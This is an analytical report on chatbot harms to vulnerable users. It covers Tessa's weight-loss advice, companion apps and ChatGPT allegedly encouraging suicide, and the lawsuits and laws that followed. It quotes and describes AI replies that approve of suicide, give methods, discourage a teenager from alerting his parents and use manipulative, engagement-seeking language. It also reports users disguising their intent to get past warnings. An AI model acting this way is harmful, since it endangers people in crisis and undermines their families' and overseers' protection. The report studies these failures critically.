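Counting calories and weighing oneself regularly, which are standard suggestions for people who want to lose weight, can worsen an eating disorder. Kendrin Sonneville, a public health researcher at the University of Michigan, told The New York Times that treatment involves learning to trust the body's signals about eating, whereas calorie counting replaces them with external rules. Most people with eating disorders are not underweight, Conason added, and gaining weight can be a sign that treatment is working. A patient who complains of weight gain may therefore be getting better, and a chatbot that helps her lose the weight hinders her recovery. According to Fortune (2023), Maxwell said that everything Tessa suggested was something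 that had contributed to her own eating disorder.

A general content filter would probably have passed these replies, because such filters screen for material that is harmful to almost anyone, such as threats or instructions for self-harm. Tessa's advice was polite, warned against rapid weight loss and suggested seeking professional help. The danger depended on who was reading, and a classifier that is given only the reply has no information about the reader.

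Rauws said the feature had departed from its guidelines only 0.1% of the time. Thompson counted 28,000 messages to Tessa over the holiday weekend when the story broke. If the feature had answered all of them, that rate would mean about 28 bad replies. An average over all messages is also a poor measure of the risk to users who ask about weight, for whom the error matters most.

Newer models still have this weakness. Wang, Chu and colleagues, including Fitzsimmons-Craft, put 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum to three recent open-weight models, which anyone can download (*Safer for Whom?*, 2026). Another model graded the replies for seven kinds of risk. The models gave high-risk replies about twice as often when given only the question as when also given a short profile of the user. Profiles that mentioned an eating disorder raised the safety scores by 10 to 14 points out of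 100, but people who do not recognise their own illness cannot supply that information.

The models' replies were also less careful for larger people. When the profile gave a high body mass index instead of a low one, replies to the same question scored about 15 points lower for two of the models and 25 points lower for the third. The true results may be somewhat worse, because the grading model rated the risk lower than a clinician did in 18% of the judgments compared and higher in only 7%.

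Commercial chatbots have the same difficulty, according to tests by Mpathic, a company that AI developers pay for safety advice. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that all the leading chatbots Mpathic tested did worse on eating disorders than on suicide because they missed subtler signs.

The simplest remedy may be for the chatbot to refuse to answer. In *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026), a clinician reviewed a sample of 268 replies and judged every full refusal safe. Even when neither the question nor the user's self-description gave any sign of risk, she marked about 30% of the advice from two of the three small models as unsafe, though she saw only 23 such replies from each. Wang and colleagues argue that a chatbot that refused every question about food or exercise would treat ordinary concerns as illness and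 deny people useful help.

The objection is strong for a general-purpose assistant but much weaker for Tessa, whose intended users were all at risk. NEDA could have banned weight-loss advice outright with little downside. *Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) proposes a filter that combines a search of messages and replies for terms such as calorie targets with a language model's own check. The filter caught every unsafe request in trials, but the conversations were artificial. A word filter may also block a user who mentions calories because she wants to stop counting them.

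### A cheap tool in place of trained people

The argument for a chatbot like the original Tessa is that even a small benefit is worth having for people who would otherwise get no help. Fewer than 20% of people who develop an eating disorder receive treatment, according to Chan and colleagues, and a scripted chatbot can serve another user at almost no cost.

For most of its users, the helpline was a better option than Tessa, even if it was slow. Its volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders themselves, could reassure a frightened child or help her explain the illness to her parents. Fitzsimmons-Craft said that Tessa was never meant to replace the helpline and was "a totally different service". When Gizmodo tested Tessa before its withdrawal, the chatbot failed to respond to the statement "I hate my body". Tessa also reached fewer people. Thompson said that just over 5,000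 had used it in 15 months, a small fraction of the helpline's users in a single year.

NEDA's worries about the helpline were still reasonable. Its volunteers had no crisis training, and a week's wait is dangerous for someone who is suicidal. These are reasons to send emergencies to a crisis line, as NEDA recommended, but they do not show that Tessa could do the rest of the helpline's work. One volunteer, Faith Fischetti, asked why NEDA could not keep both, with a chatbot to screen users at any hour and people to talk to them. The available reports do not estimate what that would have cost.

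### Retesting after a change

Tessa's designers had warned that updates could cause new faults. During their study, a new automatic reminder broke the command that let users stop Tessa's messages, and some people who demanded to be left alone kept receiving them. Chan and colleagues concluded that developers should record every change and keep reading transcripts even after a programme is considered finished. They had spent at most 60 hours over six months reading Tessa's transcripts. They published this advice in January 2022, a month before Tessa appeared on NEDA's website.

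Reddy and Reddy blame the failure on weak control of changes, among other causes. They assume Tessa was still a scripted system when it failed, which conflicts with Rauws's account, but their diagnosis fits a generative upgrade even better. A charity that relies on an outside company can require in its contract that the company change nothing without the charity's written approval. The charity also needs a record of which scripts, model and system prompt are in use each day, so that it can trace a complaint like Ostroff's to its source.

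The amount of retesting should depend on the change. A new sentence in a script needs a careful reader, but a new model or system prompt needs testing with a fixed set of messages, including questions as simple as Maxwell's, each sent several times because generated replies vary. Specialists in eating disorders should judge the answers, since a general tester might miss problems. The move from scripted to generated replies made Tessa a different treatment, and only a new trial could have shown whether it still helped.

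A deployer should also be able to switch off a new feature without losing the rest of the service. NEDA instead took down the whole programme, including the scripted conversations that the trial had supported.

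## Companion chatbots that encouraged suicide

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character, and keeps up the relationship over weeks or months. Unlike Tessa, which delivered a course, a companion has no task to finish, so its developer has reason to care mainly about how long people talk to it and whether they come back. By early 2025 people had downloaded Character.AI, the most popular of these apps, 51 million times. *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, reports that users of Nomi, a much smaller app, spent an average of 41 minutes a day with it.

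### Persona, memory and engagement

A companion chatbot's persona is a short text that gives its name, character and way of speaking. The user often writes it, and the software places it before the conversation, much like a system prompt. On Character.AI, users can also write a persona for themselves.

A chatbot's persona shapes its tone more reliably than it enforces limits. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI over the death of her son, included in her complaint some tests of whether characters followed the rules they were given. One character, instructed never to kiss anyone, "kissed" the tester after a few exchanges. Another, instructed never to swear, supplied a list of curse words on request, and in a second conversation hesitated before giving some. These were only a few trials run for a lawsuit, but they suggest that safety rules should not depend on a persona.

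The language model retains nothing between conversations, so the software stores earlier messages or facts about the user and adds them to the model's input. This makes the companion seem to know the user, and it also continues their story from one conversation to the next. If a conversation ends with a promise to be reunited, the next one starts from that promise.

Some developers also select replies for engagement. The developer of Chai, another companion app, published its method in March 2023. It trained a second model on users' behaviour, such as whether they went on chatting, to predict which replies would hold their interest. The chatbot then generated several replies, and the software sent the one that the second model scored highest. Chai's researchers reported that this made conversations up to 70% longer. A reply that drops the character and gives a crisis line number would probably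 score badly under such a system, because it encourages the user to end the chat. Researchers at Harvard Business School later found that five of six companion apps, including Chai, answered users' goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages.

### How role-play turned into agreement on Nomi

The clearest record of a role-play going wrong comes from Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcaster in Minnesota who performs readings of his conversations with chatbots. Like the Nabla team that posed as a suicidal patient, he was in no danger. He was deliberately looking for the chatbot's limits. He had talked for five months to "Erin", a chatbot girlfriend he had set up on Nomi.

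In January 2025 Nowatzki introduced a rival into the story and told Erin that this woman had killed it. Erin accepted that it was dead and said it could no longer talk. He replied that he could hear its voice in the wind and told it to speak from the afterlife, which it did. He then wrote that he wanted to be where Erin was, and the chatbot agreed that he should. He made clear that this would mean killing himself. Erin still agreed, gave him instructions and, when he said his courage was failing, told him to go ahead.

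Each reply was a likely continuation of the conversation, which by then had established that Erin was dead, that the dead could speak and that the couple longed to be together. The conversation also included months of messages in which Erin had gone along with Nowatzki's ideas. A human partner in the game would have stopped at the word "killing" to ask whether he meant it. Nothing in the text marked his remark about suicide as real and his remark about a voice in the wind as invented. Nowatzki called the chatbot a "yes-and" machine, after the rule in improvised theatre that actors accept whatever their partner proposes and build on it.

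A developer can train a model to stop role-playing when suicide comes up, or use a classifier to interrupt the role-play. Glimpse AI, which makes Nomi, did not tell Guo whether it had either safeguard.

In February Nowatzki tried again without the strange plot, using a new chatbot girlfriend, "Crystal", on the default settings. He wrote about despair and suicidal thoughts, and says that within six messages the chatbot was recommending methods. He had also switched on a feature that lets the chatbot write first, and the next day he found two unprompted messages urging him to go through with it. Sycophancy alone could have led Crystal to agree, though the story may have made Erin's agreement easier to obtain.

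Nowatzki gave MIT Technology Review screenshots of his conversation with Erin and of his exchange with the company. The screenshots show what Nomi could produce, but not how often. Other users had complained in Nomi's online forum since 2023, and one said a companion had agreed to a suicide pact, then backed down when pressed. *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* describes a researcher's separate test of the app.

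Nowatzki asked the company for a hard stop whenever suicide came up, or at least a crisis-line number attached to each reply. A support worker answered that "we don't want to put any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts". An unnamed representative later told Guo that simple word blocks and blanket refusals "have severe consequences of their own". The representative has a point, because a lonely person with no one else to talk to may feel worse if the conversation ends when they mention suicide. But the objection doesn't apply to Nowatzki's smaller request, since adding a phone number censors nothing. The company never answered that request, and the forum shut him out for a week.

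### The Belgian man and "Eliza"

In March 2023 a Belgian widow told the newspaper La Libre that her husband would still be alive if he had not talked to a chatbot. He was in his thirties, had two children, and had become extremely anxious about climate change. For six weeks before his suicide, he confided in Eliza, the default companion on Chai. Eliza ran on GPT-J, a freely available language model that Chai had trained further, and was unrelated to the rule-based program of the same name from 1966.

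The widow showed journalists the logs. According to their reports, the man came to believe that he could sacrifice himself in return for AI saving the planet, and Eliza's replies encouraged the idea. The reported replies included a statement that the two of them would live together in paradise and a question about why, if he wanted to die, he had not done it sooner.

Like Erin, Eliza treated death as a way for the couple to be together. But Nowatzki knew he had made up his plot, while the Belgian man seems to have believed in his. A model that only continues the text will tend to respond to a delusion as it would to a fantasy adventure.

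The logs are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote but weaker evidence that it caused the man's death, because he was already in severe distress and nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot. His widow believes he would have lived, which is an informed opinion that no court has tested.

Chai's founder acknowledged the case, and the company began to show a supportive text beneath conversations on unsafe topics. Reporters at Vice soon found that the chatbot still supplied harmful material about suicide when asked. Three years later, Australia's online safety regulator found that Chai had not pointed users to support services even after detecting self-harm in their messages.

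### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023, just after his fourteenth birthday. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, reset the password to his account, recovered some of his conversations and found his journal, as Tech Justice Law Project's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025) recounts. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, the company that runs the app, along with its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed their technology.

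According to the complaint, Setzer talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one that played Daenerys Targaryen. It told him it loved him and asked him to stay faithful, and some characters exchanged sexual messages with him. He allegedly became withdrawn, slept badly and left his school's basketball team. He saw a therapist five times at the end of 2023, but the therapist did not know about the app and suspected social media was the cause. Setzer wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without Daenerys, and that they both became depressed when apart.

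He also told the chatbot that he was thinking of suicide. It allegedly asked whether he had a plan, and he answered that he was considering something but was unsure. Garcia quotes the chatbot's reply as "That's not a reason not to go through with it." ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* gives a fuller version that begins "Don't talk that way", which makes the message confused rather than plainly encouraging. ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* reports that elsewhere the chatbot told him "don't even consider that!" Insurance Journal's *Teen's Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025) reports that the company cited such passages to argue that the chatbot had explicitly discouraged him.

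On 23 February his parents took away his phone after trouble at school. Five days later he found the phone and wrote to Daenerys that he would come home to her. The chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come right now, and it replied, "please do my sweet king". Moments later he injured himself, and he died of the injury about an hour afterwards.

Character Technologies argued in court that nobody had mentioned suicide in this last conversation. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, told Guo that people do not have to use the word to make the meaning clear. She is right about people, but the absence of explicit words makes the failure hard to prevent. In the story, "coming home" meant a reunion of lovers, and a filter that searched the final messages for dangerous words would have found none. A system could have recognised the danger only by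 connecting those messages with what Setzer had said before. The complaint alleges that the chatbot repeatedly returned to suicide after he first raised it. If so, his earlier disclosure shaped the story but did not lead the company to intervene.

The public record of these conversations is incomplete. Users of Character.AI can edit a character's replies, and some of the messages that Garcia recovered are labeled "edited", so she cannot tell what the chatbot first wrote. Her lawyers have seen other statements from her son's last minutes, but Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate committee that she had not been allowed to read them because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

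### The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) therefore decides what would follow in law if the allegations were correct, and makes no finding on whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

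The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. They relied on the users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway accepted that a company may defend its customers' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has held are protected because they communicate ideas. Conway replied that the company had not explained how the two were alike. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to a language model.

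The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, overstates a provisional ruling when it describes this as a rejection of the company's argument. The law blogger Eric Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, stresses the words "at this stage" and suspects that the defence read them as an invitation to try again later. He also finds it odd that a judge would need an explanation of why words are speech. EFF, an American digital rights group, argued in a brief to the court that a chatbot's output reflects choices by its makers and users, and that without free-speech protection a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. That danger is real, but even full protection for a chatbot's words would not obviously excuse a company for failing to check a child's age.

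It mattered whether Character.AI was a product because, under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. The company said it provided a service. American courts generally do not count ideas and words as products, so a publisher is not strictly liable for harm caused by the ideas in a book. Conway therefore treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report harmful messages and the characters' human mannerisms, such as saying "uhm" and appearing to type.

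Under this distinction, an age check is clearly part of the design. The message asking Setzer to come home is harder to classify. It consists of words, but no author wrote them, and the company's choices about training and safeguards affected how likely they were. A trial would have had to address how to classify such a message.

Conway also held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because the company had released an app with foreseeable risks it could control. She allowed claims against Google, as the alleged maker of a component, to continue and dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

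The case never went to trial because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families on undisclosed terms. Later plaintiffs can still use the order, but a trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts, and the allegations about Setzer's death were never proven in court.

### Character.AI's limits on minors

App stores listed Character.AI as suitable for children aged 12 and over until the summer of 2024. That December the company introduced a separate model for users under 18, with filters on their messages and the chatbots' replies. It also added a reminder after an hour of continuous use and clearer notices that the characters were not real. Some users complained that the chatbots had become dull. On 25 November 2025 the company barred under-18s from talking to its chatbots, although they could still read old conversations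 and make videos.

The ban means the company no longer has to make romantic role-play safe for 14-year-olds, if it can tell how old its users are. The ban does not protect adults like the Belgian man.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and emphasises high development costs, so the lawsuits were one of several causes.

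### Fiction, adult choice and comfort

Companies that make companion chatbots defend them partly as fiction. Character.AI displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up, and many novels and games deal with suicide without anyone holding their authors responsible. Unlike a novelist, however, a chatbot's developer receives users' messages about wanting to die while the story is still going on, and can have the software step outside the story to respond. Other users can still enjoy dark fiction, although the software will sometimes interrupt someone who was only playing.

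Companies can also argue that adults should be free to choose these conversations. Nomi's users praise its lack of filters, and Nowatzki chose every plot development in his story. The argument is fair for sexual or violent fiction that an adult creates with a chatbot. It is much weaker for someone in a suicidal crisis, which may impair judgment and often passes, and it never applied to Setzer, who was a minor.

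The best argument for companion chatbots is that they comfort lonely people, and some evidence supports it. In experiments led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 30 of them said without being asked that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and people whom the app had harmed may have already stopped using it. Still, these reports, like the Belgian widow's, are personal judgments about what would have happened without the chatbot, and it would be inconsistent to believe only the reports of harm.

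Heavy use may have different effects. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* summarises research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which found that most people formed no emotional relationship with ChatGPT. Among the minority who did, heavy use correlated with loneliness, less contact with other people and emotional dependence. The correlation does not show which came first, since lonely people may use chatbots more. None of this evidence is a reason not to add a crisis message, because a companion can comfort people without agreeing that they should die.

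### What the law now requires

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one.

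When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material for these users. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

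Under these rules, Nomi would have to provide the crisis-line message that Nowatzki asked for. Setzer's earlier messages about suicide should also have produced a referral, but his last ones might not have, because they expressed suicidal thoughts only in the language of the story. The law exempts chatbots used only for customer service, so it normally doesn't cover an airline's or a bank's assistant, even if a customer in despair writes to one.

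The European Union's new product liability directive expressly counts software as a product, the approach Garcia tried in Florida. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, which can include medically recognised psychological harm, but does not have to prove carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. Courts can protect trade secrets during the case, but a company in Character Technologies' position would find it riskier to withhold a user's last messages altogether.

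Causation will often still be the hardest thing to prove after a suicide, although a court may presume it if proving it is excessively difficult for technical reasons and the link is likely. The directive's preamble also excludes information itself, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A company that makes companion chatbots could therefore still argue in Europe that the chatbot's words caused the harm, not the software.

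## ChatGPT and the death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, for schoolwork, and had confided in it for months. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death. On 26 August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Much of the dispute is about how to interpret the chat logs, which both sides rely on.

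### From schoolwork to confidant

The family's *First Amended Complaint* is the most detailed account of the conversations. It quotes many of the messages, but its claims have not been tested in court.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He asked it about geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, and in October about driving rules for teenagers. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and had no happiness, and that his grandmother and his dog had recently died. The chatbot explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings, allegedly without suggesting professional help. When he wrote that knowing he could end his life calmed him, the chatbot allegedly replied that many anxious people find comfort in a similar thought.

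Some of these early replies are defensible, since a book on grief might also explain why people feel numb after a loss. But a trained listener who heard the remark about suicide would have asked how much danger Adam was in and tried to involve someone else.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with him by January 2025. In March he uploaded photographs of injuries from suicide attempts, and the chatbot allegedly identified a medical emergency but continued the conversation. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT told him how to hide the marks of one attempt when he asked.

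Several of the alleged replies discouraged him from relying on his family. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, the chatbot answered that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see, but that it had seen everything and was "still your friend". Later he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to, and proposed making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". If the quotation is accurate and complete, the chatbot argued against the step most likely to alert his parents.

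Five days before his death, Adam told ChatGPT that he did not want his parents to blame themselves. It allegedly replied that he did not owe them his survival and offered to draft a suicide note. In Adam's last conversation with ChatGPT, early on 11 April, it allegedly answered practical questions about his preparations and acknowledged what they were for. His mother found his body a few hours later.

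### The flagged messages

OpenAI runs a classifier that estimates the probability that a message or image contains self-harm content. The complaint alleges that the classifier flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April, but OpenAI's software never stopped a conversation. By March he was allegedly spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

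The complaint also counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. News reports often repeat this comparison, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a chatbot's replies are usually longer than the messages they answer, and a reply that recommends a suicide helpline probably counts as a mention too. The totals also do not show which of them raised the subject or whether the chatbot was encouraging him.

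The flags are more damaging to OpenAI, because a company that detects a danger hundreds of times can less easily argue that it could not have known. It is less clear what OpenAI knew at the time, because the family's lawyers may have obtained some of the scores later, by running the recovered chats through a version of the classifier that OpenAI offers to outside programmers. OpenAI's internal records should show what its system detected and whether any employee saw it.

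Even a strict rule for acting on individual flags might have missed Adam's final photograph, which showed his preparations but allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk. A classifier that scores each item separately can miss the risk in an image whose meaning depends on months of earlier messages. An ordinary program could have addressed this by counting the flagged messages on each account, so that someone with 20 in a week got a different response whatever the next message contained.

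### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company's most quoted claim is that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the family's complaint used selective portions of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December the family chose to keep only part of them sealed.

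The claim of more than 100 referrals is compatible with the family's account. Fortune reports that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources when Adam wrote about suicide and often did not. The complaint also describes individual replies that gave him dangerous information and then invited him to talk. The length of his use matters too, because even a low failure rate can produce several bad replies over many messages. If ChatGPT had responded well to 99% of the 377 flagged messages, about four replies would still have been bad, and one could be enough if it persuaded a teenager to hide his plan from his parents.

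OpenAI treats the referrals as evidence that the safeguard worked and that Adam did not follow the advice. The Raines can reply that ChatGPT detected the danger more than 100 times and each time could have done more than repeat the referral. The dates of the referrals would help to decide between these readings. If most of them came in the early months and few in April, they would support the view that the safeguard weakened over time. If they continued to the end, the question would be why the same conversations also contained the replies that the family quotes.

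### The misuse defence

OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company pointed out that under its terms of use, users must not ask for advice about self-harm or rely on the output as their only source of truth, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" in a statement quoted by PC Gamer and objected to the argument that Adam had broken the company's terms.

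The strongest part of this defence is the claim, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. Novelists and students have good reasons to ask about suicide, and a chatbot that refused them all would be less useful. But if the complaint quotes the last conversation accurately, a disguise cannot explain ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT allegedly wrote "I know what you're asking" and mentioned a date on which Adam had said he planned to die.

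The use also seems foreseeable, since OpenAI had built a classifier for self-harm and written instructions for conversations about it. A ban in the terms of use does little to protect a suicidal teenager, who is unlikely to read them first. The warning about relying on the output is even less relevant because it concerns false information, whereas the family complains that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and gave him information that was dangerous because it was accurate.

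### Why safeguards can weaken in long conversations

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* mentions a blog post, "Helping people when they need it most", that OpenAI published the day the Raines sued. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline number when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks the company's rules. The post described ChatGPT in general, so it does not establish what happened to Adam.

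The complaint supports the same point with figures from a safety report that OpenAI published in August 2025 with a newer model, GPT-5. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single message, but 73.5% when the tests had several rounds of conversation. Length may not account for the whole drop, because the longer conversations may have been harder in other ways. They were also far shorter than Adam's. A better test of the effect of length would ask the same dangerous question after one, ten and 100 earlier messages and compare the answers.

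One proposed explanation is that the model reads a growing amount of text before each reply. At first, the developer's instructions make up much of that text, but after hundreds of messages nearly all of it comes from the user and the model's own earlier replies. If those replies have treated suicide as a reasonable choice, or accepted that the user is only writing a story, the next one is likely to do the same, as happened with Nomi's "Erin". This explanation fits both the admission and the test scores, although neither rules out other causes. It also applies only within a single conversation, and Adam had many.

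ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI switched on by default, could have connected them. The complaint alleges that the feature recorded Adam's age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". The family's lawyers argue both that OpenAI used these details to keep him engaged and that ChatGPT ignored the accumulated evidence of danger. Both could be true, since the feature was designed to personalize replies, not to assess risk. But no published comparison shows how ChatGPT would have answered him with memory switched off, so the feature's role in the failure is unknown.

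There is better evidence for sycophancy in GPT-4o, though less than the complaint suggests. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote this in late April 2025 about an update that it released two weeks after Adam's death and then withdrew. The admission shows that OpenAI's training could produce excessive agreement, but it does not describe the version Adam used. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI developer called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", which is a more general criticism. Sycophancy alone also cannot explain why the length of a conversation matters, because a model may agree too readily from the first message.

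The complaint alleges that OpenAI's software had no rule for interrupting a conversation after flagging a message. This is the simplest explanation to check because it does not depend on the model's inner workings. The family's lawyers point out that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted books and song lyrics. The comparison is a little unfair, since a request for a named book is easier to recognise than an ambiguous remark about despair. It is fairer for the messages that the classifier allegedly flagged with more than 90% confidence.

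OpenAI's instructions may have made ChatGPT less likely to interrupt conversations about self-harm. In 2022, according to the complaint, ChatGPT refused to discuss the subject. In May 2024 the company told it to give users "a space" to feel heard and not to change the subject or leave the conversation, but also not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and asked for "extra care" instead. The family's lawyers note that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April.

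The timing does not show that the new instructions caused the rise, because his distress was growing over the same months. The old rule was not obviously safer either, since a flat refusal can feel like rejection and ChatGPT can listen without giving dangerous information. According to the family, the new instructions lacked a point at which ChatGPT had to move from listening to escalating. OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT's safeguards, and in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) it announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

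### Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin died by suicide at 23. His parents sued OpenAI in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after the company upgraded it to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). The law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes the end of his alleged exchange with ChatGPT, in which it approved of his decision and told him he "did good".

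These alleged final messages contain no technical information, so a filter that blocked only information about methods would have let them through. The chatbot allegedly did harm with warm, approving language, much like what it writes when someone announces a new job. To catch them, a safeguard would have to detect what the chatbot was approving of. Adding a helpline number would not have been enough, because the chatbot would still have been expressing approval of his death.

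Shamblin was also an adult, so the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025 could not have helped him, and he did not have to hide his use of ChatGPT from anyone. His case is therefore a harder test of how far a company should go when an adult user is in danger. Respect for an adult's choices may justify not calling the police or a relative after one worrying message, but it does not justify praising a decision to die.

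Four of the early suits, including the one brought by Adam Raine's parents, cite a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to Spill's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The Raines' suit is the only one of the four that also cites the manslaughter statute. These are civil cases, so nobody faces prison. The families rely on a doctrine under which breaking a protective law can count as negligence. They may have trouble showing that the aid or encouragement was deliberate, since it is unclear whose intention a court should examine when no employee wrote or read the message.

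### The coordinated cases

In February 2026 a judge coordinated 12 California suits against OpenAI, including those of the Raines and the Shamblins. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge so that courts do not duplicate work or contradict each other. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all the cases until a new judge took over. The Raines had sued more than two months before the Shamblins, so they had more to lose from the delay.

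Thirty-three coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. When Mathias began writing about suicide, ChatGPT allegedly romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers and did not end the conversation. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions.

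Mathias died eight months after the Raines sued. If his father's allegations are accurate, the problem continued after OpenAI's first round of changes. It also allegedly began differently, with the chatbot steering a conversation about books towards death before Mathias had mentioned any wish to die. In that case, a safeguard triggered only when the user expresses suicidal thoughts would have started too late.

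A central question in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would free the company from strict liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* notes that courts have usually treated software as a service. However, the judge in the Character.AI case allowed product claims about an app's design. The families base their claims on design choices, such as emotional language. The cases do not appear to have reached trial.

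In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a separate federal suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, or to make it wait for the California proceedings, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned that the state cases would not settle all of the federal suit's claims. OpenAI must therefore defend itself in federal court as well as state court, but the ruling was procedural and did not decide what caused the deaths.

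### The state suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had already sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight October suits mainly accuse the company of claiming, especially to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

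The eight suits share lawyers and contain long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations. They are also broader than the families' cases. Besides suicide and violence, they cover dangerous medical advice, delusions, poor tax advice and agents that act against the user's wishes. Iowa also makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

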